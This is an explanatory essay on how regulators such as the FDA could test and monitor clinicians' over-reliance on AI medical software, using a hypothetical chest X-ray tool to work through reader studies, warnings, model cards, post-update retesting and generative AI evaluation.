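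A trial in lung pathology shows how rare the informative cases can be. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. Even the 10% rate is good compared with the mammography experiments. But a study of an equally accurate model with 500 readings would contain about 11 wrong outputs and would provide almost no evidence of how pathologists respond to them.

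Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the clinician and the system disagree, especially when the system is wrong. This would be a change from current practice, since more than 95% of the 519 studies in a review they cite of language models in healthcare used accuracy as the primary measure. A maker already planning a reader study could add a set of films on which the software is known to be wrong and analyse them separately, which would be much cheaper than running a second study.

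### Who sets the pass mark

Since the FDA sets no numerical pass mark, a company that measures reliance has to decide what result is good enough. Schemmer and colleagues propose that people working with an AI should do better than either the people or the AI alone, though they accept that other tasks may need different standards. Their own participants did not meet this standard, and those who saw the AI's advice without explanations fell from 55.5% accuracy to 53.9%. The standard is hard to meet in medicine too. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

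The choice of test films can also determine whether a maker passes this standard. In the X-ray test, physicians score 84.5% with the software, compared with 80% on their own and 75% for the software alone. If they keep the same share of the software's correct answers and correct the same share of its wrong ones at its real error rate of 5%, they score 92.1%, below the software's 95%. Under the same assumption, they beat the software only if it is wrong on more than about 10% of films. The comparison should therefore always use the real error rate.

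Overall accuracy is a poor pass mark in any case, because it counts a missed collapse and a false alarm as equally bad. If the same percentages hold for every kind of film, 1,000 films would produce these errors:

| | Missed collapses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Software alone | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Physicians with the software | 7 | 72 | 79 |

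The physicians and the software together make more errors than the software alone, but they miss fewer collapses than either does alone, and three more patients in every 1,000 films get treatment they need. A company could reasonably prefer this arrangement to letting the software decide, despite the extra false alarms. Signal detection theory also counts against judging physicians by overall accuracy. Because the software is right so often, physicians with their present sensitivity who cared only about overall accuracy should accept about four out of five of its wrong outputs, which no regulator would want to encourage.

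Deriving the pass mark from the harm listed in the risk analysis makes more sense. Under the table's assumptions, the physicians miss fewer collapses with the software than without it as long as they keep more than 30% of their correct readings when it misses one. That is a bare minimum, since it only ensures that the software does not increase missed collapses. Each further 10 percentage points would save roughly one more patient in every 1,250 films. The company should compare the pass mark with the lower end of the interval, not with the estimate. If it had promised that physicians would keep at least 60% of their correct readings when the software misses a collapse, a result of 70% with an interval from 57% to 83% would not prove that it had met the target.

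The target also has to be set before the test. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement for human oversight could count as compliant, and a company can always justify its choice in hindsight. Their subject is the EU's AI Act, but the same could happen with a medical device whose maker chooses the films, the baseline and the target.

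Regulators are better placed than makers to set a minimum pass mark, because they see many products and do not profit from a low one. The FDA could set one for a device type through special controls. A single minimum for all AI devices would make little sense, because the harm from a wrong output and the chance of noticing it vary so much. Until such controls exist, the most practical course is for the maker to propose a pass mark, explain how it follows from the risk analysis, and ask for the FDA's view through a Pre-Submission, which the agency's 2025 draft guidance encourages for novel validation methods.

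Even if the target were met, the company would still need to examine individual errors. One of the 36 correct readings that physicians gave up in the X-ray test, for example, might trace back to an outline that drew attention to the wrong lung. Under its ordinary approach to use errors, the FDA would still expect the company to fix that problem if it reasonably could.

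## Deciding whether labels, explanations and warnings are enough

Suppose the reliance test shows that physicians abandon half their correct readings when the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung. The company's cheapest response is to tell them about the problem with a warning in the manual, a slide in the online course or a sentence beside the result, and leave the rest of the product unchanged.

If a manufacturer responds to errors on critical tasks with new instructions or more training, the FDA wants further test data showing that the fix works.

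In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a participant connects a low-suction device for draining fluid from a body cavity to a high-suction vacuum source, which could pull out tissue, because they don't know this is dangerous. The agency lists new labels, instructions and training as possible remedies, with a validation test for each. In another case, a participant tries to pause an alarm but turns it off permanently, although the word "silence" appears beside the symbol. The label contributes to the error because "silence" has meant different things on different equipment.

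### Testing a warning on the X-ray tool

Suppose the company prints "This software misses one in five collapsed lungs" beside every negative result. The warning is accurate, since the tool finds 40 of every 50 collapsed lungs. But a physician could easily take it to mean that one in five negative results is wrong, when the real figure is about one in 100. She might then reject negative results that are nearly always right.

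The company therefore has to measure both effects. Suppose that when the software misses a collapse that a physician has spotted, the sentence raises the chance that the physician stands by that reading from 50% to 70%. Suppose it also raises the share of correct negative results that physicians reject from 6% to 9%. In 1,000 films, the software misses 10 collapses, and physicians spot eight of these at first. With the sentence, they would stand by their reading on between five and six of the eight, instead of four, but they would also overrule about 27 more correct negatives. That may be a good trade if a false alarm leads to a quick ultrasound, and a bad one if it leads to a chest tube.

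A small retest would not settle the matter. If each physician sees five missed collapses, and answers from the same physician are correlated as in the earlier example, comparing 15 physicians who see the sentence with 15 who don't would give a margin of error of about 22 points either way, which is larger than the 20-point improvement itself. With 45 in each group, the margin would be about 13 points. The FDA does not ask for such a comparison, but it's hard to see how else the company could show that a warning had reduced over-reliance to an acceptable level.

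A stronger control would be for the software to request an urgent second reading whenever a physician sees a collapse and the software does not. This would cover all eight patients. But physicians who are right 80% of the time would also wrongly see a collapse on 182 of the 910 films that the software correctly leaves unflagged, so radiologists would get 190 urgent requests per 1,000 films. Extra work like this explains why makers prefer to add a sentence of text instead.

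### Rules that a maker meets by supplying information

A *model card* is a short, structured description of an AI model. The example card in the FDA's 2025 draft has places for the model's intended users, accuracy, known biases and failure modes, and the data behind it. The agency does not require a card. It based the example on research with users, and reports that people find a digital card easier to digest when they can expand one section at a time. That is a good reason to adopt the format, but an easy-to-read card may still not help a physician catch a missed collapse.

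Another American regulator, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), did require something very similar. ONC certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, certified software offering a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These included who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it learned from and how well it performed. In a letter about a plan to drop this requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

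ONC's final rule of October 26, 2026, known as HTI-5, eliminates the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication and the rest on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). When ONC proposed the rule, its reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

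The first reason deserves some scepticism, because the requirement had applied for less than two years. But a mandate to provide information produces no evidence of its own benefits, so it is hard to defend when someone asks for proof.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The best-known argument against information mandates is Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They searched the statutes of three states and found several hundred disclosure requirements, for sellers of products ranging from mortgages to dogs. A disclosure helps only if the firm provides the information and the recipient reads it, understands it and uses it to decide better. They reviewed research on whether such rules work and found failures at each of these steps.

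Some evidence on how well explanations work comes from medicine. In one study of doctor-patient conversations, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for complete informed decision making. Patients who answer simple questions immediately after a thorough explanation commonly get only a third to a half of them right. Other researchers wrote to members of health plans about how the plans paid doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat the information. Most members still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly.

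Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think disclosure can do harm. People have limited attention, so required information displaces other information that might have been more useful. A signed form can help a company defend an oppressive contract term in court, because the customer can no longer call the term hidden. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may consider the problem solved and never try anything more effective.

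Some of these findings apply poorly to AI in hospitals, because most of the people studied were laypeople facing an unfamiliar decision. Emergency physicians look at chest X-rays all the time and can understand a sentence about missed collapses. The point about attention applies better, because a hospital with 20 predictive tools would have had 620 source attributes available under ONC's rule, and a physician who has just opened an X-ray has only seconds to read them.

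In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) accepts much of the critique of disclosure but rejects the conclusion that lawmakers should abandon it. He argues that the critique applies mainly to disclosures meant to support slow, deliberate thinking, while other disclosures prompt a quick, intuitive reaction and take far less of the reader's time. He wants regulators to find out which disclosures work rather than presume that disclosure fails.

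His distinction is useful for interface design because physicians have to think deliberately to use a table of accuracy figures in a manual, but not to notice a red border around a result. But the border may only make them more suspicious of every result, without helping them recognise the wrong ones. Bubb's proposal to test is therefore sounder than a general preference for short, vivid warnings.

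### Requiring firms to show that people understand

Ben-Shahar and Schneider deliberately offer no replacement for disclosure. Lauren Willis, a professor at Loyola Law School, proposes one in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Financial firms would have to prove that their customers understand the costs, benefits and risks of a transaction when they commit to it. Independent testers would question random samples of actual customers at the firm's expense, and keep testing as the market changed.

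A bank would have to show, for example, that customers know the price of an overdraft when they are about to incur one. It could do this with a cartoon, a message or a simpler account. Willis compares her proposal to limits on factory emissions, which let the owner choose the equipment. *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, which sets out the idea at greater length, adds a standard for suitable use of the product as an alternative to one for comprehension. A review in Jotwell describes possible penalties, from investigating the firm more closely to refusing to enforce any contract term that customers systematically misunderstand.

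Part of her reasoning depends on the financial industry, where she expects firms to "run circles around disclosures" because they can profit from confused customers. A maker of medical software gains nothing from a missed collapse and may face a lawsuit over one. But it gains when physicians feel confident in its product, so it has some incentive to supply reassuring information and little to check whether the reassurance is justified.

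Her preference for testing real customers points to a weakness in human factors validation, which tests volunteers in a simulation before the product goes on sale. The X-ray company could follow her approach with data it already collects. A hospital that takes 1,000 films a month would have about 10 missed collapses, and physicians would have recorded a correct first reading on about eight. The company could compare the software's log with the radiologists' later reports to see how many of those correct readings the physicians kept. The physicians would be at work and would have used the software for months.

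After a year, the company would have about 96 such answers from one hospital, compared with 60 from the simulated test. But each time a physician gave up a correct reading, a patient would be treated late or not at all, and nobody could ethically add wrong results to real patients' records to get answers sooner. The company can therefore use field data to check whether a simulated test was realistic, but not to replace it.

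Willis questions her own proposal because understanding may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome, and because people might prefer regulators to remove bad products so that they don't have to become experts. Both doubts apply to AI. A physician may know that the software misses collapses and still accept a wrong result at the end of a long shift. Another may not know why the software withholds its result for patients who were lying down, but withholding it still protects her patients. The standard of suitable use is therefore the better model for AI interfaces, because it concerns what people do.

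### How medicine regulators test leaflets and labels

Medicines regulators have long specified much of the information that comes with a medicine, and have also wanted evidence that people can use that information.

Directive 2001/83/EC requires the leaflet inside a medicine's box in the European Union to reflect consultations with the patients it is meant for. The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes the usual method. After a small pilot, interviewers test the leaflet in two rounds of 10 people, asking each person about a dozen questions on the most important points. For every question, 90% of participants should be able to find the information, and 90% of those should understand it. This means 81% of participants, which the guideline treats as 16 of 20, should both find and understand the information.

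This is a modest standard. If only 70% of readers could answer a question, about a quarter of 20-person samples would still have at least 16 correct answers. The interviewer's questions also tell participants what to look for. Someone who passes has shown that they can find the maximum dose when asked, but they might never look for it at home. A test like this would be too easy for the X-ray tool, because nearly any physician could find the warning about patients lying down if asked.

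For non-prescription drugs, the FDA distinguishes understanding the label from making the right decision. In a label-comprehension study, people read the proposed label and answer questions about it. The company includes people with limited literacy and sets a comprehension target for each important message beforehand, based partly on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. In a self-selection study, participants decide whether the drug is suitable for them, and researchers compare each decision with the participant's medical history. An actual-use trial follows what people do with the drug once they have it.

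In practice, the FDA asks for such testing mainly when a company wants to move a prescription drug to over-the-counter sale. Many older over-the-counter products never went through it, though Willis describes it as a condition of selling a drug without a prescription.

The difference between understanding and deciding has affected actual products. In 2007, the FDA's advisers voted against non-prescription sale of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, largely because too many study participants misjudged whether they should take it. In December 2024, the agency finalised a rule for drugs that people can't choose or use safely with a label alone. A company may sell such a drug without a prescription if it adds a condition, such as a questionnaire that buyers have to complete first. The X-ray company's software does much the same by withholding the result for a patient who was lying down, so that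 safety doesn't depend on someone remembering a warning.

Regulators can also pay some of the cost. For naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, the FDA designed a model label itself, commissioned a comprehension study with more than 700 people and in 2019 made the label available to any manufacturer. The agency could do the same for warnings that many AI products share, though each company would still need to test how its users respond to its model's mistakes.

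### What experiments on AI have found

The argument for explaining AI outputs is that users who see the reasons for an answer can tell when those reasons are bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some saw only the AI's output, while others also saw which parts of the image had influenced it.

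| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The researchers had given the biased models crude faults, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations should have exposed these faults, but they recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. The interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect.

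Prinster and colleagues found something similar in *Care to Explain?* (2024), in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the relevant area marked on the X-ray were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the two groups were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. The X-ray tool's outline also marks the relevant area, so these results suggest that it will help physicians accept correct flags. They give no reason to expect that it will help physicians reject wrong ones.

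Explanations of text answers can have the same weakness. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them a way to check the answer.

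Other studies also suggest that explanations work when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. That earlier work also found that misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in text, and that people were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

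*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, also reports a small benefit from explanations. They raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with an interval from zero (no benefit) to 33%. They did not measurably reduce how often participants overrode wrong advice. Splitting the AI's advice into separate parts for each type of data, which the same experiment also tested, did reduce it.

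*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found no significant evidence that showing people explanations or the AI's confidence changed how well people and AI performed together, relative to the better of the two alone. An average over so many tasks can hide designs that work, but this result is a reason not to assume that any particular design does.

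Small differences in wording can matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly, because they relied less on the AI's wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A reviewer who checked only whether the interface expressed uncertainty would have passed both versions.

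Warnings can also replace over-reliance with under-reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic puzzles and estimation tasks with advice from a language model. Some saw a disclaimer beside the advice, some saw the uncertain parts highlighted, and some got advice that left the final answer for them to work out. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also used good advice less.

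Most of these participants were laypeople, and only two of the experiments involved clinicians reading X-rays, so the effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for emergency physicians. The experiments do show that similar-looking explanations and warnings can have quite different effects, which is why the actual wording and layout need to be tested on the actual users.

### What information does well

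A test covers only the users, cases and product version that the maker chose, but disclosed information can still help when a hospital uses the product in a way that nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital starts using the X-ray tool on patients recovering from heart surgery, most of whom have chest tubes. If the model card discloses, at almost no cost to the company, that most of the patients with collapsed lungs in the training data also had tubes, a radiologist could predict many false flags before any appeared.

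The card is also useful to people who never use the software, even if it doesn't change what a physician does in the moment. A purchasing committee can compare its figures with those of a rival product, or notice that the developer never tested the model on children. An auditor can check whether a hospital used the software within its limits. A patient who went home with an undetected collapse has a better chance of contesting the hospital's account if the known miss rate is on record.

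Good tests also depend on disclosure, because an outside evaluator can't judge whether the seeded errors were realistic without knowing how the model tends to fail. Test results can also improve the model card. The FDA's example card has room for usability evaluations, so the company could report there that physicians kept only half their correct readings when the software missed a collapse. A buyer would learn more from that figure than from the model's accuracy alone.

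Providing information costs money. Pennic puts the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, although that figure covers all of the rule's changes. But a company that has already validated its model has most of the information for a model card in its files.

### Which claims need a test

For each claim about an interface, the maker or reviewer can ask what would happen if the information were present and correct but users did not act on it. If nobody would be seriously harmed, or another control would prevent the harm, inspecting the documents and verifying any such control is enough. Otherwise, the maker is relying on users to act and should test whether they do.

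| Claim about the X-ray tool | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The card describes the hospitals that supplied the training data | Inspection of the card and the company's records |
| The software withholds its result when the image file records that the patient was lying down | Software testing |
| Physicians know that the tool is only for patients who were upright | Open questions after the simulated-use test |
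| Physicians do not rely on a result for a patient who was lying down when the image file fails to record this | Simulated use with such a film |
| The outline helps physicians find a collapse | Comparison with and without the outline, on films the software gets right and films it gets wrong |
| The warning reduces over-reliance | Comparison with and without the warning, using seeded errors and correct results |

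The kind of test has to match the claim. For example, under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems are expected to support awareness of automation bias. Asking physicians to define the term isn't enough to test this, because a physician can define it correctly and then accept the next wrong result. If the company claims an improvement, it also needs a comparison, because physicians may have done just as well without the new feature.

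If the company has already tested a warning with the same kind of physicians doing the same task, the rule lets it reuse that evidence when it corrects a spelling mistake or moves the warning to a similar screen. But it should test again if it replaces "misses one in five collapsed lungs" with "one in 100 negative results is wrong". Both statements are true of the same software, but the second could easily persuade physicians to stop looking at the films.

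## Testing again after updates, and testing generative AI

The FDA's guidance on submissions gives the example of a company that already sells AI software for detecting gastrointestinal lesions and improves the detection algorithm without changing the user interface. At the July town hall, Maiorana of the FDA placed this update in Category 1, the lowest submission category. The company only has to state that the change does not affect human factors and add a high-level summary of its evaluation, which together take two paragraphs in the agency's sample text.

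There is a good case for asking so little. The buttons, labels and training are the same, so earlier findings about how users locate and read the result still hold. Performance validation covers the algorithm. If every retraining required testing another 45 participants, companies would update less often, and patients would have to rely on the less accurate version for longer. The category governs only what the company submits, so the company still has to decide for itself whether a new user test is due.

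The argument for retesting even when an update leaves the screen unchanged is that users adapt to a product's mistakes as well as to its screen. Physicians who have used an X-ray tool for a year may have learned that it mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs, and so they discount its flags. An update can change which films the software gets wrong, and the physicians could not tell from the screen.

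### An update that hardly helps

Suppose an update cuts the X-ray tool's errors from 5% of films to 3%, mostly by removing errors that physicians often caught. Physicians reading alone are right on 80% of the films the old version got wrong, but on only 50% of those the new version gets wrong. Assume that, as before the update, they keep 70% of their correct answers when the software is wrong and are right on 94% of films when it is right.

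| Per 1,000 films | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Films the software gets wrong | 50 | 30 |
| Physicians' accuracy on those films, alone | 80% | 50% |
| Physicians' accuracy on those films, with the software | 56% | 35% |
| Software errors that get past the physicians | 22 | 19.5 |
| Accuracy of the software alone | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy of physicians with the software | 92.1% | 92.2% |

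The software makes 20 fewer errors, but the physicians' final answers contain only about one fewer. The physicians used to catch 28 of the software's 50 errors and now catch 10 or 11 of its 30.

The physicians keep 70% of correct answers in both columns. A company that repeated its reliance test and compared only that percentage would conclude that nothing had changed. After an update, it should also compare how many of the software's errors the physicians fail to catch.

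Physicians may also check the software less carefully after the update if they find it wrong less often. If missed collapses fall in proportion, from 10 to six per 1,000 films, and physicians rely on the software as much as before, the number that get past them falls from 4.4 to 3.9. But if they kept fewer than about 53% of their correct readings, more missed collapses would get past them than before the update. Greater trust would also lead them to dismiss fewer correct flags, so the net effect could be beneficial or harmful, and the company can't determine which without testing users.

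The company can check cheaply, without recruiting new participants, whether there is reason to worry. The X-ray tool records each physician's reading before it displays a result, so the company can run the new version on stored films and look up how often those first readings were right on the films the new version gets wrong. A drop from 80% to 50% would show up before release. If there is no drop, the company has some evidence for its two-paragraph statement to the FDA.

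The FDA's example also assumes that the labelling stays the same. If the company prints "This software misses one in five collapsed lungs" beside each negative result, the update makes that sentence false, because the software now misses about one in eight. Correcting the sentence changes the labelling, so the update no longer fits Category 1. A competitor that prints no figure could make the same update and send the two paragraphs. The rule therefore gives makers a small reason to keep accuracy figures out of the labelling.

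### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker get the FDA's agreement to future updates in advance. In its marketing submission, the maker describes the changes it plans, how it will test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The head of a consultancy that helps makers through FDA review described the idea to an FDA committee as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved," as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

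Those tests usually concern the model's accuracy, but a plan can include testing with users. The statute lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes made under a plan, and it does not limit these to the performance of the model alone. A plan for the X-ray tool could look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on more films, with the same users, patients and screen |
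| Test of the model | The new version misses no more collapses and raises no more false flags than the old one |
| Check of its errors | Physicians' stored first readings are right on at least 75% of the films it gets wrong |
| User test, if the errors fail that check | 30 physicians each read 10 films on which the new version misses a collapse, mixed with films it gets right |
| Condition for release | No more missed collapses get past the physicians than before |

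The update in the worked example would fail the check of its errors and go to a user test. With 30 physicians, the estimate that 3.9 missed collapses get past them would have a margin of error of about 0.5, so the company could not be confident that it had improved on the old figure of 4.4. The company and the FDA should therefore agree before the test on how much uncertainty they will accept, so that the company doesn't have to argue about it after seeing the result.

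Makers like these plans because they save time. A user test takes weeks, and making it conditional limits that delay to the updates that need it. But a plan only takes effect when the maker changes something. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the quality-system regulation has the same limit, because after release a design change triggers new verification, whereas a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. Users' behavior can also drift without an update, as when physicians check the X-ray tool less and less over the course of a year.

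### Monitoring reliance after release

In September 2025, the FDA requested comments on the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including human-AI interaction and triggers for reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It received more than 100. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for that reporting, and device companies asked the FDA to use its existing rules, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. One group quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* said that the agency's January 2025 draft on AI "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after release.

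The easiest record to collect is the *override rate*, the share of outputs that users reject. Before the update, physicians would override the X-ray tool on 85 of every 1,000 films, 57 when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. After the update, if they relied on it as before, they would override it on about 69 per 1,000.

Now suppose there was no update, but the physicians have grown careless and catch only half as many of the software's errors. They would override it 71 times. The company sees the override rate fall from 8.5% to about 7% in both cases, although the software has improved in the first and 36 errors in every 1,000 films get past the physicians in the second, up from 22. Chance makes the rate even harder to interpret, because the number of overrides at a hospital that takes 1,000 films a month would commonly vary by about nine from month to month without any change in behaviour.

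| Record | Change in reliance it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Physicians accept or reject more outputs than they used to | Whether they were right to do so |
| Time each film is open before the first reading | Physicians have stopped examining the films | The difference between a quick expert and a careless one |
| First readings, final answers and radiologists' later reports | Physicians give up more correct readings, or correct fewer wrong ones | Errors that the radiologist also overlooks |
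| Complaints and incident reports | The cause of a particular error | Errors that nobody noticed |

The third record is the most informative, but if the radiologist also sees "No collapsed lung detected" before reading the film, the same bias can affect the report and lead the company to count a wrong output as correct. At least some of the films should go to a radiologist who has not seen the result.

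Incident reports work better for pumps than for AI, because a nurse usually knows when a pump has stopped, while a physician who sends a patient home with an undetected collapse may never learn of it. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes comments in which the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to update its adverse event reporting system to reflect the features of AI.

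The company has the software's log and each hospital has its radiologists' reports, so they have to agree to combine these records, preferably in the purchase contract. Ten hospitals of this size would supply about 80 cases a month in which a physician had spotted a collapse that the software missed. That is enough to notice within a few months if physicians start abandoning many more of these correct readings. The company should decide in advance how large a drop in the share they keep would make it run a new user test, because the log can show that reliance has changed but seldom shows why.

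### Why generative AI is harder to test

Suppose the company adds an assistant based on a large language model. Physicians can ask it about a film in their own words, and it answers in prose.

The use-related risk analysis requires a list of every user task, but nobody can write a complete one for the assistant. One physician may ask whether the lung has collapsed, and the next may ask whether the patient can fly home on Friday. The FDA accepts that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (Ong, Ning, et al., 2025) also lists broad functions and non-deterministic outputs among these models' challenges.

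A maker can shorten the list by narrowing what the product does. According to Innolitics, in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in which a language model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol and a clinician's supervision. The maker of such a product can list the decisions users have to make, even if it can't predict every sentence they will type.

Variable outputs also mean that the test is not the same for everyone, because two participants who type the same question can get different answers. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer in 2% of conversations, there is only a 26% chance that any of 15 participants will see it. Retests are less convincing too. When nobody made the infusion-set error after the redesign, the maker could reasonably credit the new screen. But if a dangerous answer doesn't reappear in 15 new conversations, the maker may have fixed the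 problem or the result may be due to chance.

Wrong answers are also harder to recognise in fluent prose. MedTech Dive mentions the risk of "hallucinations" that appear authentic. When the original tool wrongly displays "No collapsed lung detected", a physician has only the film to judge by. The assistant, making the same error, might add that the lung markings extend to the chest wall on both sides. A careful radiologist would write the same about a healthy chest, so the physician has a reason to believe it. Even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial scored lower when ChatGPT's advice was faulty.

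The company can deal with part of this by running two kinds of session. During development, it lets physicians ask the assistant whatever they like and records their questions to learn which tasks belong in the risk analysis. In the validation test, it replays wrong answers that the assistant has given before, so that every participant sees the same errors. The live model can then answer any follow-up questions. Its reply may support the error or correct it, as it would in a hospital, and the company should analyse the two outcomes separately. This method measures how physicians respond to known errors, but it provides little information about errors that the assistant has not made yet.

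### What the FDA is considering

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal authority.

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes. The first is what the function does and how independently it does it, ranging from giving information that does not push the user towards any action, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on an incorrect output.

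In the agency's examples, some of which Innolitics reproduces, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on both axes. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Wrong advice can do harm in either direction, since a device that sends everyone to the emergency department also fails. The agency would also consider whether users can judge an output for themselves. The same output may carry different risks for a patient and a professional, or for a generalist and a specialist, according to the law firm WSGR.

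Lenz compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ordinary risk management, because an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight. The comparison is sensible if the oversight works, but supervision makes a function safer only to the extent that the supervisor catches its mistakes. A function's position on the chart does not show how often that happens.

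For evaluation before release, the FDA is considering a *competency-based* approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first go through benchmarking, a set of standardised tests without patients. These would cover safety, clinical proficiency and whether performance holds up across different conditions, with extra tests for devices that plan and act on their own. Some tests would address the problems described above, for example by repeating and rephrasing the same question to see how much the answers vary.

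The agency would then look for clinical confirmation that the device works in realistic conditions. It describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour.

| Approach | What happens | Whose performance it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored information from real patients | The device's |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden from those giving the care | The device's |
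| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | The device's, with a scripted user |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians assess real cases | Mainly the device's |
| Prospective study | The maker follows the device's use in new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | The device's and its users', if they see and act on the outputs |

The FDA wants to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed," rather than the language model inside it. This is better than testing the model alone because the interface and the safeguards around the model affect what users see. But testing the device does not necessarily include testing how people use it. Only the last approach in the table would normally show whether clinicians follow wrong outputs, and the agency says not every device would need such a study.

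The plans include automation bias among the things to test when benchmarking how a device communicates. A benchmark can detect wording that might encourage over-reliance, such as false certainty, but it can't show whether that wording misleads anyone, because no real users take part.

In a passage quoted by DHInsights, the agency writes that, depending on the intended use, the right comparison might involve "the clinician and device working together as a human-AI team." If the agency adopts this idea, it should ask for separate results on cases where the device's output is wrong, because a team's average performance can rise even while clinicians give up many correct answers, as the reader-study calculations for the X-ray tool showed.

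The most contested question is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests only one version on one population, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Lenz is doubtful because, in her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to follow through on a similar exchange it offered in earlier guidance.

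The exchange has some appeal for reliance, because habits form in use and a short test cannot reproduce them. Under the agency's proposed monitoring, the maker would repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of inputs and outputs, and look for drift in performance. As WSGR describes them, though, all three methods examine the device, and none requires a record of what the user did next, so a device could pass every check even if its users had stopped questioning it. Adding the user's decision to the samples that clinicians review would fill much of this gap with little extra work.

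The FDA also asks how makers should handle changes to a model that another company supplies. The supplier may update the model without involving the maker, so a user test could become outdated without the maker knowing. Contracts that lock the model version or require notice of updates would help. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night. This would catch many changes in the outputs, but the maker would still have to find out whether users respond differently to the new outputs.

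### The comments and what has happened since

The docket closed on October 19 with more than 500 comments and a wide variety of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

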